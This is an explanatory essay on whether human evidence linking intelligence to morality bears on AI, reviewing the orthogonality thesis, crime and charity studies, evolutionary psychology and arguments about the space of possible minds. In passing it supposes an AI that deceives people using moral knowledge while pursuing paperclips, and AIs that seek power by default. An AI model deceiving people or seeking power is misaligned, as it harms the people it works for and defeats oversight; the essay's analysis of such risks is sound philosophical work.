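# Why defenders of the orthogonality thesis call humans the wrong reference class for AI

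## The objection from human intelligence and morality

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its goals, so a very capable machine could have nearly any goal. Critics argue that smarter machines may behave better, since smarter humans seem to do so on some measures. Defenders reply that this inference fails because all humans share one evolved psychology, which a machine need not have.

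In the defenders' terms, the critics have picked the wrong reference class. A reference class is the group of known cases from which one infers what a new case will be like. A city that wants to know what a new tram line will cost looks at what other tram lines cost, and the estimate is only as good as the resemblance between the new line and the old ones. For questions about intelligence and conduct, humans are the obvious class, and people reach for it readily. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of them, participants rated an AI system, read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence, and rated it again. They now thought it more moral. (They also thought it more dangerous.)

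The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that an agent with any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Most of what people do in a day serves instrumental goals instead, such as earning money in order to eat.

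By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the ends. He illustrates how narrow this definition is with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be a superb planner, which is enough to make him intelligent in the relevant sense. A critic can make the thesis false by defining intelligence to include good judgment about ends, but is then rejecting a different claim from the one Bostrom makes.

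### Three claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from that.

The possibility claim, which Bostrom's wording expresses, is that a highly intelligent agent with almost any final goal could exist. He adds in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal may be far from easy in practice. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version that excludes awkward cases. Taken literally, he says, the thesis is false, because an agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down will never get anything done. Outside such cases, he holds that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less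 any final goals".

Armstrong does not think his arguments prove this for the machines humans could actually build. For those, he argues for the weaker claim that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

The no-correlation claim is a forecast that intelligence and good goals will be uncorrelated among the AI systems people actually build, so knowing how capable a system is would not help predict its goals. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong argues for this claim in his paper. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow target in the space of goals, and he limits the practical relevance of the thesis to a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

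These claims are easy to confuse. Myers and Everett point out that the thesis is fully compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment in practice. About a page later, they write that an AI agent's intelligence should carry no diagnostic information about its goals, which is the no-correlation claim. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes this habit. Its author polled readers on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author admits that respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no logical implication". Still, the name encourages the mistake, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

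A correlation between intelligence and morality among humans cannot refute the possibility claim. Tall people are heavier than short people on average, but some tall people are light. The variety of human goals supports the defenders' case, at least up to human levels of intelligence. Armstrong argues that if humans can build AI at all, they could build one with any goal a person has ever had, however niche or pathological.

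The human evidence might count against the constraint claim, depending on what "extremely little constraint" means. As *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* notes, the phrase could mean that very few pairings of high intelligence and goal are impossible. A correlation between intelligence and moral conduct in humans would again be irrelevant to that claim. The phrase could also mean that high intelligence is about equally likely to occur with any goal. A human correlation would be some evidence against that, and against the no-correlation claim, provided that whatever links intelligence to conduct in people would also do so in machines.

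So a critic who cites human data to refute Bostrom's sentence is overreaching. But a defender who meets a forecast about real AI systems by repeating that a paperclip-obsessed genius is conceivable has not answered the critic either. (The paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can, is the stock example in this debate.)

### Aaronson's argument

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was spending a year on safety work at OpenAI when he wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He grants that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, but rightly directs his objection at the thesis "in its practically-relevant version". He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. Orthogonal lines meet at ninety degrees, and Aaronson thinks the angle between intelligence and goodness is large but less than that.

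Aaronson's main argument starts from his belief that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He thinks it has done so by broadening their circles of empathy, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. If knowledge only made agents better at getting what they already want, education would be good when given to people who share one's values and bad when given to anyone else, and nobody could regard it as a means of moral improvement. He concludes that the practical version of the orthogonality thesis must be false. He allows for exceptions, and says the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's nuclear weapons, had never learned how to build them.

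Applied to machines, the point is that the paperclip maximizer would have to be very strange. In the usual story, it knows human moral philosophy better than any human does so that it can deceive people, yet it never uses that knowledge to examine its own directive. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. Some people with enormous IQs care mostly about their next dose of heroin, but he thinks something usually has to cause intelligence and goals to diverge that far.

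Aaronson considers the objection that many Nazis had doctorates. He answers that they were mostly second-raters who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. He also calls the Second World War a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won in part because it attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people.

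The wartime argument is the weakest part of Aaronson's case. Many of the Allied scientists he lists were Jews whom the Nazis would have driven out or killed whatever their principles, so their choice of side is little evidence of how intelligence affects morality. The Soviet Union was also on the winning side. And anyone can draw up a list that supports the opposite conclusion, as Armstrong does at the start of his paper. His list includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics and a committed Nazi, along with humanitarians such as Darwin, and he takes it as a hint that intelligence does not much affect ethics. This is an odd opening for a defender of the orthogonality thesis, because it treats humans as a fair guide to the question, just as Aaronson does.

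The argument from education is harder to dismiss, but education is not the same as skill at prediction and planning. Schools teach values along with facts. A society can come to abhor slavery without its members getting any better at working out how to achieve their goals.

Other critics argue that intelligence and goodness would go together in any mind. The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that if there are true facts about morality, intelligent agents will tend to have true moral beliefs, because they tend to have true beliefs in general. It adds that believing something is wrong is a strong motive for not doing it, and concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. If that were right, the human pattern would be one instance of a general law, and the choice of reference class would hardly matter. Bostrom had already replied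 that an agent might plan impeccably and yet lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully, or might have some other desire strong enough to override them. He does not say how likely either of these is, and he does not need to in order to defend the claim that such agents are possible.

Some critics also say that defenders have never dealt properly with criminology and IQ research linking higher intelligence to less crime and violence. These critics argue that if intelligence and goals are independent in machines, someone should explain why they are apparently not independent in people.

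### What the human data show

Lower intelligence is linked with violent crime, and the link is not small. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) matched the test scores of 700,514 Swedish men, taken at compulsory military enlistment around age 18, with the national register of convictions from 1973 to 2009. On a nine-point scale with a mean of 5, brothers in the sample with no violent conviction averaged 5.2, and those with at least one averaged 3.8. Among full brothers, the gap was 0.72 standard deviations. A randomly chosen unconvicted man would score higher than a randomly chosen convicted man roughly seven times in ten.

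Some of that association comes from family background. The researchers compared brothers, who share parents and often a home, to see how the coefficient relating test score to risk of conviction changed. It was −0.19 across the whole full-brother sample, −0.16 within pairs of half-brothers who grew up apart, −0.13 within pairs of half-brothers who grew up together, and −0.10 within pairs of full brothers. Noise in the test accounts for part of the drop, because comparing brothers magnifies measurement error. But with a test of plausible reliability, noise alone would have reduced the full-brother figure only to between −0.14 and −0.17. Roughly 60 to 70 percent of the association therefore remains after removing what full brothers share.

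Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The first is that more intelligent offenders may be caught less often, and a conviction register only includes those who were caught. Frisell and colleagues note that earlier research found the same association in self-reported crime, which makes it unlikely that evasion explains all of it, although people also differ in how candidly they report their crimes. The second is that income affects the motive for crime. Adjusting for the income of a man's childhood household barely changed the results, but the study did not adjust for his own income as an adult. A man with a good salary has less reason to rob anyone, even if he has the same goals as a robber.

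Newer work looks at good deeds, which fear of prison cannot explain. The economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson used Swedish registers covering 1.2 million people, most of them men who had taken the enlistment tests. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40 percent more likely to give to charity, 31 percent more likely to vote in a European Parliament election and 14 percent more likely to own a car that ran on alternative fuel. The association shrank by about half when the economists compared 5,786 pairs of male twins. The links with giving and voting remained, but the link with cars was no longer statistically significant. Adult income did not explain the pattern. Education explained part of it, which fits Aaronson's story about schooling fairly well. The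 registers could not capture volunteering or unpaid help to neighbors, so less intelligent people may be generous in ways the study missed.

Personality research finds a much weaker link between intelligence and niceness. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Of Anchors & Sails*, pooled studies relating 79 personality traits to 97 cognitive abilities. The trait closest to ordinary niceness is agreeableness, which includes compassion, politeness and lack of aggression. Of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use, it had the fewest and smallest connections to ability. Compassion seemed to be an exception, correlating at .26 with general mental ability across 357,568 people, a medium to large effect by the standards of personality research.

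Nearly all of those people came from Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. In an appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the same researchers recalculated the correlations without it. The correlation between compassion and general mental ability fell to −.01. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 3,021 people, but the correlation for agreeableness as a whole was also −.01, in a sample of 329,621. Using the .26 as proof that smarter people care more about others therefore means relying mostly on one survey of teenagers.

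Smaller studies differ even in the sign of the correlation. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found a correlation of −0.24 between agreeableness and general ability among 299 Spanish university students.

Surveys of what people say they value come closest to measuring final goals, and their results are mixed. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a study of more than 15,000 Australian adults in which more intelligent people endorsed benevolence and universalism more strongly, and tradition, security and conformity less strongly. *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports two British studies, with 1,320 participants in total, in which more able people less strongly endorsed moral foundations, the basic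 intuitions about matters such as harm, fairness, loyalty and authority that one school of psychology treats as the roots of moral judgment. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who cares little for authority and tradition will score low on part of the moral foundations questionnaire. People disagree about whether such a person is morally better or worse.

More intelligent people are more likely to stay out of court and to do some public-spirited things, but intelligence has little to do with how kind they are. Industriousness was one trait that correlated strongly with ability in the pooled data, at .32, and hard work is useful to an agent with almost any goal. The crime figures fit the same reading, because foreseeing a prison sentence takes the ability to predict consequences. Charitable giving fits less well, because it costs the giver money and its association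 with intelligence held when Elinder and Erixson took income into account. This is probably the critics' best human evidence. It counts against the no-correlation claim if whatever makes intelligent Swedes more generous would also be present in an intelligent machine.

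## One evolved psychology

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis think that whatever makes intelligent Swedes more generous works through motives that all humans inherit but a machine need not have. Their first premise is that human minds are all very similar. If so, even a register of 1.2 million people covers only one kind of mind.

### Why complex traits spread to everyone

The premise is called the psychological unity of humankind, and its main support comes from genetics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, sets out the argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). He starts from complex adaptations, which are evolved traits that need many genes working together, such as an eye or, he thinks, an emotion.

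Suppose gene B improves an animal's eyesight, but only if the animal also carries gene A. While A is rare, most animals with B get no benefit from it, so selection barely favors B. Once nearly every animal has A, B helps almost every animal that carries it, so it spreads too. A third gene that depends on both can then spread. The eye evolves through a series of such steps, with each gene becoming nearly universal before the next becomes common.

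Yudkowsky gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each occurring independently in 10 percent of the population. The chance that one individual has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. An animal that already carries one of them has a one in 100,000 chance of having the other five, so on average the gene brings almost no benefit.

Even if each of the six genes occurred in 90 percent of the population, only 53 percent of individuals would have all six. With a hundred genes at 99 percent each, the figure would be 37 percent. (These calculations treat a gene as simply present or absent, which is cruder than real genetics.) A trait that needs many genes can therefore work reliably only if nearly everybody has nearly all of them.

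Sexual reproduction matters here because it breaks up lucky combinations of genes. An animal that cloned itself would pass on all six genes together, but a parent in a sexual species passes on a random half of its genes. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had made this argument at much greater length in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They ask what would happen if only women carried the genes for building a womb and only men carried the genes for male organs. Their children would inherit a jumble of the two sets, and hardly any would have a working version of either. In reality, both sexes carry both sets, and a genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which set becomes active. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines this.

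Tooby and Cosmides apply this to personality. If some people had a complex emotional makeup that others lacked, the genes for it would have to be present in everyone, with a switch to turn them on. Quantities can easily vary from person to person. They imagine a mechanism for aggression that all humans share, with a threshold that differs slightly because of genes, so that some people become aggressive more easily. Only the threshold would be heritable, because everyone has the same mechanism.

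A trait can be built by genes and still have a heritability near zero, because heritability measures how far genetic differences explain the differences between individuals. Almost everyone is born with two legs, so there is hardly any variation to explain, and the heritability of leg number is about zero even though genes build legs. Studies showing that intelligence or agreeableness is heritable are therefore not evidence against the psychological unity of humans.

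Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein and the village idiot must have had nearly the same brain design. Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common gene variants that happened to work well together, and each of his children would have inherited about half of them.

Bostrom makes the same point by comparing Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the British slapstick comedian. Their personalities seem very different, but he thinks this is only because people compare them with other people, and that among all possible minds the two are very similar. An observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose, and under a microscope would find the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron.

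The visual similarity of human brains illustrates a shared human psychology well but is poor evidence for it. A stroke that destroys a small patch of tissue can leave someone unable to speak, and Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences which look small "can be functionally profound". Because two brains could look alike and still have belonged to people who wanted very different things, the case for a shared psychology has to come from genetics.

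### Objections from biology

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post attacked its genetics. One correctly pointed out that gene B can spread when only 20 percent of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm without it. If B gives a 5 percent advantage alongside A and none otherwise, its average advantage is 1 percent, which is enough for B to spread in a large population. Yudkowsky was wrong to say that A must become nearly universal first. But as B spreads, A becomes more useful too, so both should still end up nearly universal. The objection also weakens as the number of genes grows. In the six-gene case, the same 5 percent advantage shrinks to an average of 0.00005 percent, far too little for selection to act on.

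A more serious objection is that some variants survive because they are rare. Predators learn to look for prey of the usual color, so unusually colored prey escape more often, and neither color replaces the other. The same can happen with behavior. One commenter cited a species of cuttlefish in which some males mimic females, a strategy that coexists with the ordinary male one.

Tooby and Cosmides anticipated this. They accept that an advantage to being rare can keep different types in a population, and they mention game theory models in which aggressive "hawks" live alongside peaceable "doves". They deny only that the types could differ by whole suites of genes, because sexual reproduction would break up the suites. The difference would have to come from a switch, one or a few genes, or the environment. They expect genetic switches for personality to be rare, since an individual usually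 does better by responding to its circumstances, but they do not rule them out.

This concession matters because a single switch could affect the motives at issue. Some researchers have proposed that psychopathy is a strategy of this kind, which succeeds while most people are trusting. If so, a small minority of people would differ from the rest in whether they care about others at all, and the genetic argument would not rule this out.

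Small genetic changes can also have large effects. In *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending agree that humans have had too little time to evolve new complex adaptations since they began to leave Africa, but argue that minor changes have spread fast enough to give different populations slightly different minds. Their best examples are animals. Male wolves help raise their pups and male dogs generally do not, though people domesticated dogs from wolves only about 15,000 years ago. A breeding program in Russia produced friendly foxes in about forty years.

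Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending have good evidence that human bodies have evolved in recent millennia, including the spread of adult milk digestion and some forms of resistance to malaria. They drew heavy criticism for extending the argument to temperament and intelligence, especially for claiming that centuries of moneylending raised the intelligence of Ashkenazi Jews. Evidence that a gene active in the brain has spread recently does not show how it affects behavior. Also, no human society has controlled mating as strictly as dog breeders do.

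Tooby and Cosmides also cite surveys in which 85 percent of human genetic variation lay within local groups and only 7 percent between races. Small differences in many genes can still add up if their effects run in the same direction, so these figures do not settle whether populations differ psychologically. Tooby and Cosmides already allow that populations might differ a little in something like the threshold for anger, so the dispute is over the size of such differences.

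The dog example matters more to the argument about machines than the dispute over human populations does. Dogs presumably have most of the wolf's machinery for parenthood, yet the males mostly do not help raise their pups. So shared machinery does not imply that everyone's motives are about equally strong. Another commenter made the same point about pity, saying that perhaps all humans have the capacity for it, but the amount they feel ranges from a great deal to none.

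Yudkowsky also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises, keeping secrets and becoming sexually jealous. He adds that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions, and treats this as a startling confirmation of the theory.

Psychologists have disputed the claim about faces. Lisa Feldman Barrett, probably its best-known critic, argues that angry people may scowl, cry or smile depending on the situation and the culture, and that a scowl can just as well mean concentration. She also doubts that anger and fear are built-in categories, and thinks people assemble them from simpler feelings using concepts they learn. Even on her view, humans share the simpler feelings, such as pleasure and distress. Yudkowsky was too confident about faces, but his argument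 depends little on that claim.

### How much unity the reply needs

Suppose every trial of a new fertilizer took place in well-watered fields. Even if the trials showed beyond doubt that more fertilizer produces more wheat, it would be foolish to use them to predict the harvest in a desert, because none of them tested the fertilizer without water.

Defenders of the thesis point out that the men in the Swedish registers differed in intelligence, but nearly all of them could feel guilt, cared about somebody and wanted other people to think well of them. Intelligence may have improved their conduct by helping them act on those motives, for instance by making it easier to foresee whom a punch or a theft would hurt. If so, the registers cannot show what intelligence does in a mind that never had those motives.

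This reply requires only that nearly everyone has the same basic social motives. Those motives can vary in strength, even greatly between Arendt and Hill, just as the fields in the trials could vary in wetness. The biological objections mostly concern how strong a motive is, so they don't refute this modest version. Yudkowsky's line that humans "must all be very nearly clones" is a much stronger claim than the defenders need.

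The exception is people who seem to lack one of the motives altogether, who offer the closest human test of whether intelligence can supply a missing motive. Myers and Everett point to work suggesting that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well without feeling any pull to follow them. That favors the defenders, since intelligence apparently did not supply the motive. The evidence is modest, because these people are unusual in other ways too, and none of them is far more intelligent than the rest of humanity.

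The premise that humans share one evolved psychology is in some tension with Armstrong's appeal to the variety of human goals, but both can be true because the same psychology can produce different goals. The same loyalty can attach to a football club, a nation or a sect, and people may die for any of them.

### Why people overlook it

Yudkowsky thinks people take shared human psychology for granted, just as they walk into a room without checking it for oxygen. An anthropologist who visits an unfamiliar tribe records which stories its members tell, but would hardly think it worth reporting that they tell stories at all.

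Yudkowsky takes this further in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008). People predict one another largely by asking what they themselves would do, which works because their brains are so alike. The method fails on anything with a different structure, and the failure is hard to notice because a human brain mostly comes up with options that a human might like. In Yudkowsky's example of a tribe facing a food shortage, somebody might propose that each couple have only one child, but nobody would think to propose that all couples have as many children as possible and then eat each other's, starting with the girls.

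Yudkowsky's example of the mistake comes from biology. According to his *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), several biologists before 1966, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. But if some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare feed the cubs of foxes that did not hold back, and the genes for restraint die out.

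Wynne-Edwards's answer was that groups that held back would be less likely to starve, so they would outlast groups that did not (Sinervo, 1997, *Levels of Selection*, a set of university lecture notes). Critics such as G. C. Williams replied that a cheat would outbreed everyone else in its group long before whole groups died out. Mathematically, restraint can survive, but only under demanding conditions. The fitness an animal loses by holding back, divided by the fitness its neighbors gain, has to be smaller than the average relatedness between neighbors. In one simulation that Yudkowsky describes, unselfishness survived alongside selfishness when it reduced an animal's fitness by 3 percent and groups had 25 members. Doubling either the fitness loss or the group size eliminated it.

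The biologist Michael Wade then artificially imposed group selection on flour beetles. He repeatedly selected whole groups by size, favoring large groups in some lines and small groups in others. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, the lines chosen for large groups averaged 178 beetles per group and the lines chosen for small groups averaged 20. Yudkowsky discusses only the lines chosen for small groups. He says those beetles took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than practicing restraint.

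Wade's results were messier than Yudkowsky's telling suggests. On average, adults in the small-group lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than adults in the control lines, which Wade had not selected by group. Some small-group lines may still have turned to cannibalism, which the average would not show.

Group selection can also produce results people would find charming. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14 Group Selection in the Laboratory*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson, a leading advocate of group selection, describes William Muir's experiments with laying hens. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell, because the best layers were often bullies who kept the others from laying. When he bred from every hen in the best cages, he got peaceful birds, and production rose by 160 percent in six generations. *The prospects of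 selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that deaths in the group-selected line fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth.

So Yudkowsky's lesson needs restating, because selection does not always produce ugly results. The hens became peaceful because Muir was selecting for eggs per cage and fighting reduced egg production. Someone who expected peaceful hens because peace is nice would have been right by luck. Yudkowsky is also guessing when he says that a love of natural harmony misled the biologists. Wynne-Edwards proposed a mechanism that could work in principle and overestimated its strength, which scientists do for many reasons.

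Myers and Everett found that participants thought an AI was more moral after a breakthrough had raised its intelligence. They also tested whether people expect a more intelligent AI to have better motives. In one study, 362 British participants rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI on seven-point scales, before and after an increase in intelligence. The instructions defined intelligence narrowly, much as Bostrom does.

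Participants reasonably thought that both would now understand morality better, by about 2.4 points. They also thought that both would be more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. After the change, they trusted OmegaAI more but did not trust Tom more. In another study, researchers asked 365 people directly how much the breakthrough would change such motives. These participants expected about the same improvement in the man and the AI.

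The inference that the defenders warn against is evidently common, at least among British adults judging a fictional AI. It is less clear that they make it by mistaking machines for people. If they were only applying a human pattern to machines, the effect should not have been twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom. Myers and Everett suggest that people see basic decency as natural even in a dim human, but think a machine would have to work morality out by reasoning. On that explanation, the participants were closer to the moral realists, who expect a good enough reasoner to discover what is right and then do it, and were not picturing OmegaAI as a clever human.

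## From humans to minds in general

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis need a second premise, that minds in general can differ from one another far more than humans do. If every possible mind shared human psychology, humans would be a good guide to machines. Defenders usually picture a mind design space that contains every possible mind, with similar minds close together and everyone who has ever lived in one small spot.

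In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (June 2008), Yudkowsky draws the space of possible minds as a sphere, with humanity as a dot inside it. An ellipse around the dot holds minds that might be much smarter than humans but would still be people in a recognizable sense. A larger region around that holds whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds all other minds, including AIs too odd to fit in any of the smaller regions.

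Yudkowsky says that asking what AIs will be like is a trick question, because it treats them as a natural class. Two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia, which both make ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. He compares having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. This should trouble pessimists as well as optimists, since saying that AIs will turn out ruthless also treats them as a natural class.

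### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky supports the picture with a count, limited to minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. A bit is a choice between two options, so each added bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. Ten bits allow 1,024 descriptions, and a trillion or fewer allow about two to the trillionth power, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. A claim that all these minds have some property fails if a single one lacks it, so it has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has the property has as many chances to be true.

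The exact number hardly matters. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with a billion binary choices, and *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that Yudkowsky edited with others, uses a million bits. With either number, it looks risky to claim that every highly intelligent mind is moral and safe to claim that some highly intelligent mind wants only paperclips.

But a chance is only a case to check, and a huge number of cases can all come out the same way. The claim that some square number ends in 7 has infinitely many chances to be true, but it is false because squares end only in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9. A critic who thinks that intelligence leads any mind to moral truth is proposing such a rule, and the number of possible minds does not refute it. That number is more effective against someone who offers no rule and simply can't imagine a brilliant mind with a stupid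 goal.

The count is also not a measure of probability. Just as most strings of letters are not novels, most strings of a trillion bits do not describe minds, and nobody knows what fraction do. Developers also don't make an AI by picking a string at random, so even if nearly all possible minds were indifferent to people, it would not follow that the next AI will probably be indifferent too.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers whether agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power. It suggests that if they would, people should not be extremely confident before deploying an AI that it won't. This conclusion is suitably modest, because a fact about most possible goals can justify that much caution but isn't enough to establish whether the danger is 2 percent or 60 percent.

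In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky calls the counting argument "exceptionally generic" because it would work equally well for any property of a mind, though he still thinks it carries weight. The same article has a better argument. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. Their planning would consist of factual questions about which actions lead to how many paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions without being paid.

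Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion by imagining an oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Someone could connect it to an AI with human-level ability and any goal. The lesser AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible therefore has to make the strong claim that the oracle is impossible too.

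These arguments support the possibility claim much better than the count does because they describe how the strange mind would work, but they don't make such a mind any more likely.

### Less human than an alien

Bostrom also draws a comparison with extraterrestrials, using Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

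Bostrom argues that even the insect would be more likely than an AI to have human-like motives. Because it evolved, it would probably care about things like food, injury, disease and offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. Bostrom says its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi.

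His book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the passage almost word for word, with a few changes of emphasis. The paper's "small and fairly tight cluster" of humans among possible minds becomes "tiny" in the book, and Arendt and Hill change from "close neighbors" to "virtual clones". The book also drops the statement that goals and intelligence can "freely vary", which makes it a little clearer that the thesis is about what is possible. But he opens the next chapter by recalling that the link between intelligence and final values has turned out to be "extremely loose". That sounds like a finding about how often the two go together, which nothing in the earlier chapter establishes.

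A page later, Bostrom says more carefully that people cannot assume a superintelligence will share the values they associate with wisdom in humans, such as benevolence, scientific curiosity and humility. The alien comparison supports this claim well, because evolution gives a reason to expect certain motives in any evolved creature but not in an AI. An AI might still acquire similar motives in some other way. Bostrom's own example is a detailed digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after somebody made it superintelligent. Humans would be a sensible reference class for that machine because it would lie close to them in the space of possible minds, however large that space is.

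Some critics reject the separation between intelligence and values altogether. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore considers the usual paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. Intelligence may well be value-laden in animals, but Bostrom already expects evolved creatures to have values that suit their way of life. A spider's values presumably shape what it learns, but they don't include concern for the flies it eats. To conclude that intelligent machines would be decent, critics would have to show that intelligence brings particular values with it, including concern for others.

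Bostrom also claims that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. In the book, he adds that a programmer could easily measure how many digits of pi a machine has stored, but would struggle to measure human flourishing or global justice. This claim is about what people are likely to build, so counting possible minds cannot support it. It also depends on programmers writing an AI's goal into its code, which is not how companies make today's language models. A commenter on the online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* grants that the thesis holds in principle, but calls its practical version obviously false because some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others. Bostrom evidently agrees that some are easier, but he and the optimists disagree about which ones.

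### Why the human pattern might not carry over

Intelligence could improve human conduct without improving a machine's. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent's good conduct equals its skill multiplied by its concern for others. Suppose also that every human has a concern of 1, while other minds can have a concern of 0 or −1. More skill would then improve a human's conduct, but it would make no difference to the conduct of a mind with a concern of 0 and would worsen the conduct of a mind with a concern of −1.

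| Skill | Conduct if concern is 1 (humans) | Conduct if concern is 0 | Conduct if concern is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Skill improves the conduct of agents who care about others, makes no difference to the conduct of indifferent agents, and worsens the conduct of malicious ones. A researcher who could study only humans would find that conduct improves by one point for every point of skill, and might conclude that skill makes agents good. But the size of that improvement reflects how much concern humans have, and skill did not create that concern.

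Humans need not be identical for this to work. If their concern ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, with no connection to skill, conduct would still rise by one point on average for each point of skill. But the example understates the harm from indifferent agents by scoring their conduct at zero. A skillful machine that cared nothing for people could do them enormous harm while pursuing something else.

In an online argument about crime and IQ, one defender of the thesis dismissed extrapolating from the human correlation to superintelligence as not worth engaging with, and offered an analogy with rockets. Big rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones startups make, and the very small ones armies use blow up all the time, by design. That pattern doesn't imply that a hastily built rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V would be safe.

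The critic had a good answer to the rocket analogy. Large rockets are probably safer because an explosion would cost more, so their makers spend more on testing. That explains why size alone would not protect the giant rocket. But nobody tests clever human brains more thoroughly than other brains, so the analogy does not explain the human pattern, which is what the critic asked for.

The worked example offers the kind of explanation needed, which is that intelligent people behave better because they are better at acting on a concern that nearly everyone has. This explanation also fits the finding that agreeableness has almost no correlation with general ability. But the example's numbers are made up, so they are not evidence for it, and surveys of people's values give conflicting results.

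Researchers could test the explanation by comparing people who care a lot about others with people who care very little. If conduct depends on skill multiplied by concern, intelligence should improve conduct much more among the caring people. If clever people mostly avoid crime because they foresee prison, intelligence should reduce convictions among callous people too. Neither result would be very reassuring about machines, since a machine might have no concern for others and no reason to fear prison.

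Defenders can suggest a possible cause of the human pattern, which partly meets the critic's demand, but they have not shown that it is the actual cause. Until they do, they are wrong to treat the pattern as worthless. It is weak evidence about machines, and would be stronger for a machine whose motives arose in much the same way as human motives did.

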